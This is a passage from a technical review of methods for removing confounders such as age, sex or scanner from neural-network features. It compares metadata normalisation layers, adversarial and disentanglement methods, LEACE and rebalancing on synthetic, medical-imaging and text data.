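Shah and colleagues compared the three layers on their version of the synthetic test, training each network 100 times. The first part of the table shows the difference between average accuracy and the 83.3% ceiling, in percentage points. The second part shows the dcor² between features and confounder, averaged over the two groups of images.

| Batch size | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
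|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from ceiling** | | | | | |
| No correction | 10.49 | 10.49 | 10.50 | 10.52 | 10.55 |
| MDN | 8.13 | 4.93 | 3.21 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PMDN | 4.65 | 3.49 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| R-MDN | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| **dcor² with the confounder** | | | | | |
| No correction | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.296 |
| MDN | 0.988 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
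| PMDN | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.095 |
| R-MDN | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

R-MDN worked at every batch size, with its largest lead at small batches. It was no better than MDN at a batch size of 256, and MDN left less of the confounder at 1,024. PMDN was much better than MDN with tiny batches, but this test does not support the claim that it is independent of batch size. Its accuracy moved closer to the ceiling as batches grew to 256, and it left the most dependence with the largest batches.

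### When the confounder changes over time

In continual learning, a network trains on data that arrive in stages, without access to all the earlier data. The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the network learned from old data. A confounder whose relationship to the label changes between stages makes this worse. Busch, Kamath and colleagues found that dealing with such confounders is far harder than preventing ordinary forgetting (*Where is the Truth?*, 2025).

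Shah and colleagues built three synthetic datasets of similar blob images, with five stages each. At the first stage, the brightness of both the signal and the confounder ranges from 3 to 5 in one group and from 4 to 6 in the other, so a network that ignores the confounder can reach at most 75% accuracy. Over the later stages, the two groups' confounder ranges move apart in the first dataset, and their signal ranges move together in the second. In the third, both happen, until at the last stage the signal no longer distinguishes the groups and the confounder identifies them perfectly. An unbiased network should then be only 50% accurate, while one that uses the confounder can reach 100%.

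The table shows the average distance from the ceiling, in percentage points, over all five stages after training on the last one. The final column shows the distance on each new stage before the network trained on it.

| | Confounder changes | Signal changes | Both change | Both change, next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18 | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| BR-Net | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MDN, separate network per stage | 25 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
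| PMDN | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| R-MDN | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

R-MDN came closest to the ceiling on average, but PMDN and BR-Net, the adversarial network that penalises squared correlation, also removed most of the bias. The MDN figures are weak evidence of how well MDN works, because each stage had its own network and the first three columns depend on the one trained only on the last stage. Its scores of 25, 13 and 13 are what random guessing would give.

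When Shah and colleagues gradually faded the confounder out of the test images, R-MDN's accuracy stayed the same, while BR-Net and PMDN did badly once the confounder was absent. R-MDN was also the only method that removed the confounder after a few passes through each stage's data, which matters if the data will not be available for long.

R-MDN did less well in harder versions of the test. With a vision transformer, it reduced the average distance from the ceiling only from 11.0 points to 6.1. In another dataset, the confounder moved to a different part of the image at each stage. R-MDN reduced the average distance after the last stage from 12.4 points to 4.6, but on stages it had not yet trained on, it reduced the distance only from 25.0 points to 23.8. Coefficients learned for a confounder in one place seem to help little when it moves.

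### Skin lesions and Alzheimer's scans

The skin-lesion test used 10,015 photographs with seven possible diagnoses and age as the confounder. Shah and colleagues divided the photographs into five stages. Half of those in each stage came from one age band, from under 20 in the first stage to 60 or over in the last. The table includes two continual-learning methods that don't use age. Learning without forgetting trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and PackNet reserves some of the weights for each stage. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five test sets.

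| | dcor² with age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.086 ± 0.034 | 71.0% ± 6.3 |
| BR-Net | 0.054 ± 0.053 | 72.5% ± 6.3 |
| PMDN | 0.260 ± 0.062 | 67.5% ± 9.5 |
| R-MDN, before the output layer | 0.048 ± 0.025 | 69.2% ± 7.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.051 ± 0.041 | 73.6% ± 7.6 |
| Learning without forgetting + R-MDN | 0.035 ± 0.021 | 71.9% ± 7.4 |
| PackNet | 0.047 ± 0.030 | 68.5% ± 7.5 |

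Only PMDN differs clearly from the other methods, because it tripled the dependence on age. Most of the other differences are within about one standard deviation. PackNet, which was not designed to remove confounders, had a dcor² nearly identical to that of R-MDN. Adding R-MDN to Learning without Forgetting lowered the average dcor² further, but by less than one standard deviation.

Shah and colleagues emphasise that R-MDN improved backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier stages after later training. Backward transfer was 0.125 with R-MDN and 0.028 without correction, but R-MDN's standard deviation was 0.212, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Forward transfer, which measures performance on stages the network has not yet trained on, fell from 0.51 to 0.40.

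The Alzheimer's test used 3,880 scans of 573 people, divided into five stages by year, with age and sex as confounders. A vision transformer classified the scans as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or healthy control.

| dcor² with the confounders | Impairment | Controls | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| PMDN | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.16 |
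| R-MDN | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

Both layers removed much of the dependence among people with impairment and among controls, where the difference between the layers is negligible. R-MDN was better for Alzheimer's disease, but this column is the least reliable because the first stage contained only six scans of people with the disease, and dcor² tends to be high by chance with so few scans.

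R-MDN was slightly less accurate than the other two networks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the other networks' use of the confounders, and note that those networks' performance on later years declined after training on the first stage. They left BR-Net out of this test because they consider adversarial training unsuitable for more than one confounder, so the result cannot confirm Vento and colleagues' finding.

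### Sex classification in 10,686 children's scans

The largest test used ordinary training, with all the data available from the start, to predict sex from the brain scans of children aged 9 or 10. On a five-point scale of pubertal development, girls averaged 2.18 and boys 1.37. MDN, with batches of 128, left more dependence on puberty than no correction did.

| | Accuracy | Boys identified | Girls identified | dcor², boys | dcor², girls |
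|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.9% | 85.4% | 88.3% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| BR-Net | 81.6% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MDN | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| PMDN | 86.4% | 84.3% | 88.6% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| R-MDN | 85.1% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

BR-Net lost five points of accuracy without reducing the dependence for boys, and reduced it only modestly for girls.

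Shah and colleagues favour R-MDN, mainly because it identified boys and girls about equally often, whereas PMDN remained better at identifying girls. PMDN did at least as well on the other measures. It was 1.3 points more accurate and had the lowest dependence for boys, about a third of R-MDN's. For girls, the difference in dependence between the two methods was within one standard deviation. R-MDN's improvement over no correction was clear only for girls.

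All these values are small, so there was little dependence to remove. It is also unclear whether BR-Net and R-MDN were less accurate because they lost a shortcut or because they lost useful information. Sex and puberty were related in the same way in the test children as in the training children, so the shortcut still worked. It would have helped to test the models on a subset of boys and girls matched for puberty, as Zhao and colleagues did when they tested CF-Net on adolescents.

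Maps of the most influential brain regions give R-MDN some support. The uncorrected network relied partly on the cerebellum, the region that puberty affects most in these data. With R-MDN, the cerebellum was not among the network's ten most important regions.

### Is PMDN hard to tune?

Shah and colleagues criticise PMDN because its penalty weight is "very difficult to tune" and its results vary widely between runs. Vento and colleagues report steady results and say their implementation does not depend on this weight. Both could be right if they ran different procedures. Shah and colleagues describe PMDN as minimising the full penalty objective, whereas the published algorithm uses separate losses. If their version also trained the network to lower the regression error, it would have favoured features that encode the confounder, which might explain PMDN's poor result on skin lesions. However,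 three of PMDN's developers also worked on R-MDN, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. The two learning rates in the published algorithm may also be hard to balance.

The synthetic test gives strong evidence that PMDN's accuracy varies widely between runs. With batches of 1,024, the 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy over 100 runs was ±2.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs, compared with about 1.5 for R-MDN. With batches of 256, PMDN's average was only 0.23 points from the ceiling because errors in both directions largely cancelled out, but individual runs had a standard deviation of about 7 points. Vento and colleagues' table for the 1,262 brain scans could not have revealed such a problem because it gives no measure of spread.

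A separate research group also got disappointing results from PMDN. *RegBN* (Ghahremani and Wachinger, 2023) introduced a competing layer that fits a regularised regression in each batch, and tested it on similar synthetic images. The highest accuracy possible without the confounder was 87.5%. A simple network reached 96.2% with no correction, 93.4% with PMDN, 91.9% with MDN and 87.3% with RegBN, so PMDN removed less of the confounder's influence than MDN did.

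PMDN used batches of 50 and MDN batches of 200, which should not have mattered if PMDN were independent of batch size. But the metadata included 13 irrelevant columns, such as a fake label, and Ghahremani and Wachinger blame these for PMDN's failure. They also describe PMDN's coefficients as trained only on the main task's loss, which again does not match the published algorithm. On Alzheimer's scans, they report balanced accuracies of 50.1% for MDN (standard deviation 5.6 points) and 49.6% for PMDN (7.5 points), which are too close to separate.

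PMDN worked well on the children's scans, but a single successful run is weak evidence that it will do so again. Anyone who uses it should train several networks from different starting weights and measure how much of the confounder remains in each.

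## Whether a removed confounder can still be recovered

Features can still encode the confounder even if the adversary ends training at chance accuracy. The adversary has a limited size, and the features change while it trains. Suppose one feature is +1 for older people and −1 for younger people, and the adversary has learned that +1 means older. The feature extractor can make the adversary's predictions wrong by swapping the signs. If the adversary relearns the rule and the extractor swaps the signs again, over many rounds the adversary is right about half the time. The feature still identifies the age group perfectly throughout, so a probe trained on the finished features would be 100% accurate.

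### Probing adversarially trained text features

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet's emojis, which they had deleted from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They applied gradient reversal with an adversary trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from the writer's location and wording, so they closely follow dialect. They then froze the features and trained a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. All combinations of label and attribute were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

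| Main task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended within 4 points of 50% in every case. The probe most likely did better because it could train on features that no longer changed. The adversary's limited capacity cannot explain the gap, because the probe had the same architecture and training data. Overfitting does not explain it either, since probes also recovered the attributes from the tweets used in adversarial training.

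Making the adversary stronger helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy in predicting race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network could not learn the main task with ten. When race and sentiment were associated in the training data, as a confounder and label would be, a probe tested on balanced data predicted race with 73.5% accuracy if the network was trained without an adversary and 60.6% if it was trained with one.

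*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on other texts. Probes of the adversarially trained network were still about 53.5% accurate on new authors from the original collection. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, their accuracy was between 48% and 53%, except for age on blogs (55.1%). Probes of the unprotected network did no better on these other texts, so much of what the probes had learned seems to have been specific to the original collection.

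This weakens the evidence for gender and age more than for race, which the follow-up did not retest. Elazar and Goldberg's race probe did better on 166,000 new tweets (59.7%) than on the original test set. A probe's failure on hotel reviews also shows only that the rule it learned does not transfer to them, and a new probe trained on labelled reviews might still succeed.

Newer methods also leave traces of the confounder. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used a method that maps each group's features to matching distributions. They then trained five probes of three kinds and reported the best result. On chest X-rays, the AUC for predicting the patient's sex fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64. No method they tried removed the attribute completely.

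### Linear erasure with LEACE

A confounder can be removed completely if the only concern is linear predictors. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) edits a trained network's features without retraining it. It relies on a theorem that, for a categorical confounder, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the features have the same average in every confounder group. This condition is equivalent to every feature having zero covariance with the confounder.

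The "if" part holds for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, because spreading predictions around their average can never lower the expected loss. Replacing everyone's features with their group's average therefore cannot make a linear predictor worse. If the group averages are all equal, this replacement gives everyone the same prediction, so the original predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

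For a single yes-or-no confounder, the LEACE formula simplifies to

*r*(**x**) = **x** − **s** · [**s**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − μ)] / [**s**ᵀΣ⁻¹**s**],

where μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and **s** lists each feature's covariance with the confounder. The term **s**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − μ) is, apart from its scale, the best linear estimate of the confounder from the features. LEACE subtracts the part of the features that goes with this estimate. It therefore does not need a new patient's confounder value, whereas metadata normalisation does.

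Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and only the first, *x*₁, differs on average between two scanners. LEACE replaces *x*₁ with 0.6*x*₂ and leaves *x*₂ unchanged. Setting *x*₁ to its overall average would also equalise the scanners' averages, but the average squared change would be 1 instead of 0.64. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit equalises these averages with a smaller average squared change.

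"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tested the method on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. After gender was erased from the features, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. Accuracy for profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the profession classifier was retrained on the erased features, the difference rose to 0.158. Preventing linear predictors from recovering gender therefore does not guarantee equal treatment of men and women within each profession.

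Nonlinear probes can often recover what LEACE has erased. In the earlier example, a feature was −1 or 1 on one scanner and −3 or 3 on the other. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but the feature's square identifies the scanner every time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same problem in features from four image networks. They erased facial attributes from photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute. Averaged over the pairs, the AUC for the erased attribute was:

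| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.86–0.90 |

The score of 0.50 is not evidence of removal, because LEACE guarantees it on the data used to fit the edit.

LEACE can also leave linear information about age among people with the same diagnosis. In the 1,000 scans, suppose a feature averages 0 for healthy people and 1 for ill people, whatever their age. Its average is then 0.95 among the older people and 0.05 among the younger, because 95% of the older people are ill and only 5% of the younger. If the edit equalises these averages but keeps the difference of 1 between ill and healthy people of the same age, older people must score 0.9 lower than younger people with the same diagnosis, a difference that the original feature did not have.

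He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. After LEACE, their best probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. The AUC over all patients was 0.804, which on its own would have suggested that the features contained nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because knowing the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

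LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A version that equalises the averages within each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.865 and left about the same amount of information about the tube (0.767).

### How regression can add the confounder to a feature

Hamdan and colleagues traced confound leakage, in which residualisation makes a confounder easier to recover, partly to features that take only a few values. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, is "yes" for 5 of 10 people scanned on machine A and 6 of 10 scanned on machine B. Regressing it on the machine amounts to subtracting each machine's average:

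| | Original values | Average | Values after regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 or 0.5 |
| Machine B | 0 or 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 or 0.4 |

The original feature identifies the machine for at most 11 of the 20 people. After the regression, the feature averages zero on both machines, so a linear model can do no better than guessing the same machine for everyone. But each of the four values now occurs on only one machine, so a decision tree, which classifies by a series of cut-offs, can identify the machine for all 20 people. If 90% of ill people were scanned on machine B and 90% of healthy people on machine A, a decision tree could diagnose 90% of people correctly from a feature unrelated to the disease.

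A slight imbalance is enough to cause this kind of leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the "confounder" was the label itself, and a yes-or-no feature was perfectly balanced across it. Swapping two values of the feature within each part of the data raised the AUC after regression from 0.50 to 1.00. Rounded measurements can leak in the same way. Many layers of an image network output exact zeros, even though their features are not rounded, and subtracting a different amount for each scanner turns those zeros into values that identify the scanner.

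Continuous features can still leak the confounder if their distributions differ in shape. For example, if a feature has two peaks on one machine and a single peak on the other, aligning the averages can move the single peak into the gap between the two, making it easier to recognise. Small leaks also add up over many features. With 100 random, skewed features and the label as the confounder, a model that combines many decision trees explained 23% of the label's variance after regression, but none when the features were normally distributed.

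The most worrying example was a test for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) based on 6,016 speech features from 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Depression was strongly related to ADHD in this sample, and regressing out the depression score alone raised the AUC to 0.91. A clinic might mistake this for a better ADHD test, when the model was probably detecting depression. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller improvement after regressing out sex, age and education, and also attributes it to leakage.

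Better performance after regression may come from leakage, or from removing noise that hid a real signal. Hamdan and colleagues' test can distinguish the two by shuffling the features before the regression, which destroys their relationship with the label. The shuffled ADHD features still gave an AUC of 0.84 after depression was removed, which points to leakage. Passing this test does not rule out leakage. In one simulation, the leak depended on the relationship between the feature and the confounder. Ordinary shuffling destroyed that relationship too and missed the leak, but shuffling within each confounder group revealed it.

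He and colleagues found that regression can also make a confounder easier to recover by subtracting too much. When they regressed chest-tube status out of the X-ray features without including the diagnosis in the regression, a neural probe's AUC for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited features. The label column in metadata normalisation is meant to prevent this error.

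### Comparing measures of removal

Probes and distance correlation measure whether the features contain information about the confounder, while accuracy on matched or shifted data shows whether the predictions rely on it. The table applies both kinds of measure to three imaginary networks trained on the 1,000 scans. The first network's features contain only the true diagnosis. The second network's features contain the diagnosis and the age group, but its last layer ignores age group. The third network's features contain only the age group, which it uses to make its predictions.

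| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and unused age | Age only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy for age, everyone | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe's balanced accuracy for age, within each diagnosis | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| dcor² with age, within each diagnosis | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic accuracy, age-matched sample | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Diagnostic accuracy, association reversed | 100% | 100% | 5% |

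A probe of the whole sample is the least informative measure here, because it scores highly even on the ideal network. It can also miss confounder information that remains among examples with the same label. On Dutch census data, Parikh and colleagues aimed for marginal independence from a protected attribute. The best probe's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52 on the whole sample, which is close to chance, but rose slightly from 0.77 to 0.79 among people with the same label.

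Even within a diagnosis, a probe's score is only a lower limit on how much confounder information remains, since a better probe might find more. It is best to train several kinds of probe and test them on new people. Distance correlation requires no training, but it can be low even when a probe recovers the confounder well, as the retrained age probe in the CF-Net study showed. A low correlation between predictions and the confounder is even weaker evidence of removal. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that predictions can be uncorrelated with a confounder after residualisation and still carry its bias.

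Accuracy on a matched subset most directly tests whether the network will still work when the confounder no longer helps. Its main weakness is sample size. With 100 matched people, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Reversing the association makes reliance on the confounder more obvious, but leaves even fewer people if the test set must come from the same data. Scans from another hospital avoid this shortage, although a fall in accuracy there could be due to other differences between the hospitals.

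How people use the features determines which kind of measure matters more. If a hospital uses only the final diagnosis, age information that the classifier doesn't use does no harm. If the hospital shares the features or retrains the last layer, a new classifier could use that information.

### ICON: estimating what a network uses

Testing on matched or shifted data becomes impractical with dozens of possible confounders. *ICON decomposition*, by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), instead estimates how much of the variation in each layer goes with each recorded variable, after accounting for the others and the label. A variable that matters in early layers but disappears before the output is probably encoded but unused. The method has four steps:

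1. Collect a layer's features for a few hundred people, along with the recorded variables and the label.
2. Find the weighted combination of features and the weighted combination of variables that have the largest covariance. Subtract what they explain and repeat until little covariance is left.
3. For each pair, rank the variables by the size of their weights and add them to a regression in that order. Each variable gets credit only for variance that those above it have not explained.
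4. Add up each variable's credit over all the pairs, and report the variance that nothing explained.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on a skin-cancer network trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. They inserted the artefact into the test images so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the artefact, while the share measured with a linear probe rose to as much as 12%. When they trained networks on images with the artefact, ICON's estimate at the output rose with the strength of the shortcut, reaching 43%.

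They also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other variable, and almost nothing to drinking after accounting for sex. A network retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reached only 53.3%, which supports the interpretation that the original network relied mainly on sex rather than drinking.

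For a network that predicted age from brain scans, a linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. ICON attributed about 77% of the output to age and under 1% to all other variables combined. The remaining 22% was unexplained and could reflect an unrecorded variable or a nonlinear relationship. In statistical tests, the predictions showed no significant dependence on employment status or sex once age was known.

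ICON has a low rate of false alarms, but it can understate a network's reliance on a confounder because it attributes shared variance to whichever variable has the larger weight. Suppose a network's output is 0.6 × diagnosis + 0.4 × age group, with both variables standardised and correlated at 0.9, as in the 1,000 scans. ICON would attribute 97% of the output to diagnosis and 3% to age, so a substantial reliance on age would look negligible. On a test set where age and diagnosis are unrelated, it would attribute 69% to diagnosis and 31% to age.

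## Adversarial and disentanglement methods tested side by side on medical images

In most of the experiments so far, the designers of a new method also set up the rivals they compared it with. Müller and Berens instead compared existing methods on the same test: an adversarial network, three forms of disentanglement, and rebalancing, which changes only the training data. They measured how well each network diagnosed when the association between label and confounder was reversed, and how much information about the confounder a probe could still find in the features. On chest X-rays, the network trained with rebalancing diagnosed almost as well as the best of the others, but its features retained much more information about the confounder.

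### Three datasets with a 95% association

| Images | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick lines |
| Chest X-rays | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or none | Sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | An artificial filter, applied or not |

The filter weakens a narrow band of fine detail in the retinal scans, to imitate noise from the imaging device.

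Müller and Berens selected training images so that the label and the confounder agreed 95% of the time, while each was still split about evenly between its two values. This matches the pattern in the example of 1,000 scans. In the X-ray data, almost all patients with an effusion were men and almost all those without one were women.

Each network was tested on three sets of images. The original set came with the dataset, the balanced set has no association between label and confounder, and the inverted set reverses the 95% association. For the retinal scans, the original set contains no filtered images. Each method was run five times on different parts of the training data, and the version with the lowest validation loss was used for testing.

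### The methods compared

Every network reduces an image to four numbers. In the baseline, two of them feed a classifier for the label and the other two feed a classifier for the confounder. Nothing keeps information about the confounder out of the first two. Rebalancing trains the same network but samples the rare combinations of label and confounder more often, so that all four combinations are equally common. In the 1,000 scans, each of the 50 exceptions would appear 19 times.

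The adversarial network uses gradient reversal on all four numbers, and its adversary is trained on all patients together, not separately within each diagnosis. The disentanglement methods use the latent-splitting loss and measure dependence between the label part *z*₁ and the confounder part *z*₂ with distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Müller and Berens also combined each method with rebalancing.

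To estimate mutual information, they used MINE, the method that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced. It relies on the bound

MI(*z*₁, *z*₂) ≥ E_real[*T*] − ln E_shuffled[e^*T*],

where *T* is a network that gives each pair (*z*₁, *z*₂) a score. The first average is over real pairs and the second over shuffled pairs, which combine parts from different images. Training *T* to raise the right-hand side tightens the bound. The best possible *T* is the logarithm of how much more common a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones, and it makes the two sides equal.

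Suppose *z*₁ holds the true diagnosis and *z*₂ the true age group in the 1,000 scans. The two match in 95% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled ones. The best *T* is therefore ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 for a match and ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 for a mismatch, which gives a mutual information of 0.495. A cruder *T*, equal to 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, gives only 0.33.

This is a weakness when the aim is to reduce dependence. The encoder can lower the estimate either by making the parts more independent or by finding features that *T* scores badly. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) points out that minimising a lower bound does not guarantee a decrease in mutual information. Belghazi and colleagues prove that a suitable *T* exists and that the estimate converges with enough data. But according to *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence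 Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025), current theory does not explain whether training finds a good *T*. Müller and Berens reduce the risk by updating *T* on several batches for every update of the encoder.

### Why MMD does not measure independence

MMD compares two distributions using a kernel, or similarity function, *k*. For a batch of *N* images, Müller and Berens compute

1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} *k*(*z*₁ᵢ, *z*₁ⱼ) + 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} *k*(*z*₂ᵢ, *z*₂ⱼ) − (2/*N*²) Σ_{i,j} *k*(*z*₁ᵢ, *z*₂ⱼ).

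The first two terms are the average similarity within each part, and the last is twice the average similarity between the parts. With a suitable kernel, the population value is zero only if *z*₁ and *z*₂ have the same distribution.

Two parts can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent, as the earlier example of an exact copy showed. They can also be independent and still have a positive MMD, for example when *z*₁ is −1 or 1 and *z*₂ is −3 or 3.

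The formula even penalises an exact copy slightly less than independent parts with the same distribution. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) derives the standard estimator for two independent samples, but here both parts come from the same images. If *z*₂ is an exact copy of *z*₁, identical points have a similarity of 1, and different images have an average similarity of *m*, the formula gives −2(1 − *m*)/*N*. This is −0.02 for *m* = 0.5 and the X-ray batch size of *N* = 50. For independent parts with the same distribution, the average is zero.

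MMD can measure the dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂ if it compares real pairs with shuffled pairs, as MINE does. Funke and colleagues mention this as an alternative to the adversarial network they used for the same comparison.

### Diagnosis when the association reverses

The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over the five runs. Chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Retinal scans, inverted |
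|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 79 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 88 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 83 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 | 85 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 79 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 88 | 85 | 98 |
| MINE | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 | 86 | 84 | 97 |
| MMD | 91 | 74 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 82 | 77 | 93 |

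The methods differed most on the X-rays. A classifier that used only sex would have an AUC of 5% on the inverted set. The baseline's AUC was 46%, so it had learned something about effusions, but sex often outweighed this. This would not have been visible on the original X-ray set, where the baseline's AUC was 79%, the same as on the balanced set. On the original retinal scans, the baseline's AUC was 99%.

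Rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing were effectively tied on inverted X-rays, given standard deviations of 3 to 5 points across runs. Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than either alone. The evidence comes mainly from the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC from 90% to 98%. But the standard deviation for rebalancing alone was 9 points on those scans, and the whole original test set had only 500 images. Rebalancing did not improve MINE's results on any of the three inverted sets.

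Some of the same researchers found a similar ranking in an earlier study with a larger network, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024). AUCs on inverted X-rays were 45.8% for the baseline, 53.4% for distance correlation, 67.4% for the adversarial network, 79.8% for rebalancing and 87.7% for MINE. These results show that the ranking does not depend on one network, but because the images came from the same collection, they do not show whether it would hold for other diseases.

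The adversarial network may have done poorly on X-rays partly because its adversary was trained on everyone, which penalises a correct diagnosis. But rebalancing removes this problem, and the adversarial network combined with rebalancing still reached only 72%, well below rebalancing alone.

### Equal accuracy with different features

Müller and Berens then tested how well a nearest-neighbour probe could identify the confounder from *z*₁, the part meant for the label. The probe finds the 30 images with the most similar features and predicts their most common confounder value. They ran it on balanced data, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The adversarial network doesn't split its features into parts, so the probe used all four of its feature values.

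| Method | Line thickness | Sex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
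| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalancing and MINE had almost the same AUC on inverted X-rays, but the probe identified sex 67% of the time with rebalancing and 52% with MINE. On the digits, line thickness was slightly easier to predict from the features after rebalancing than in the baseline. Rebalancing still raised the inverted AUC from 88% to 97%, so the label classifier had evidently learned to ignore thickness.

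MMD with rebalancing is the most extreme case. Its inverted AUC on the digits was 97%, yet the probe could predict line thickness from *z*₁ with 98% accuracy. In the retinal scans, the filter was easier to predict from *z*₁ than in the baseline, as were drusen from *z*₂ (80%, up from 61%). Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that training made the two parts resemble each other, since that lowers the penalty.

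Rebalancing sometimes removes the confounder from the features. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added a strip of red or blue noise to handwritten digits. After training on balanced data, the strip's colour could no longer be read from the network's features (48.6%, against 99.6% without balancing). Müller and Berens' result may differ because their encoder also had to predict the confounder, line thickness, so it had to compute it, and nothing kept that information out of *z*₁.

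### Why distance correlation needed rebalancing

On inverted X-rays, rebalancing raised the AUC of the distance-correlation network by 36 points but did not help MINE. The 1,000 scans suggest a reason. The distance correlation between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is 1 if both hold age and still 0.9 if *z*₁ holds the diagnosis instead, so giving up the shortcut lowers the penalty by only 10%. The same change lowers the mutual information by 29%, from 0.693 to 0.495. After rebalancing, a correct split brings both measures to zero, so the penalty clearly favours it.

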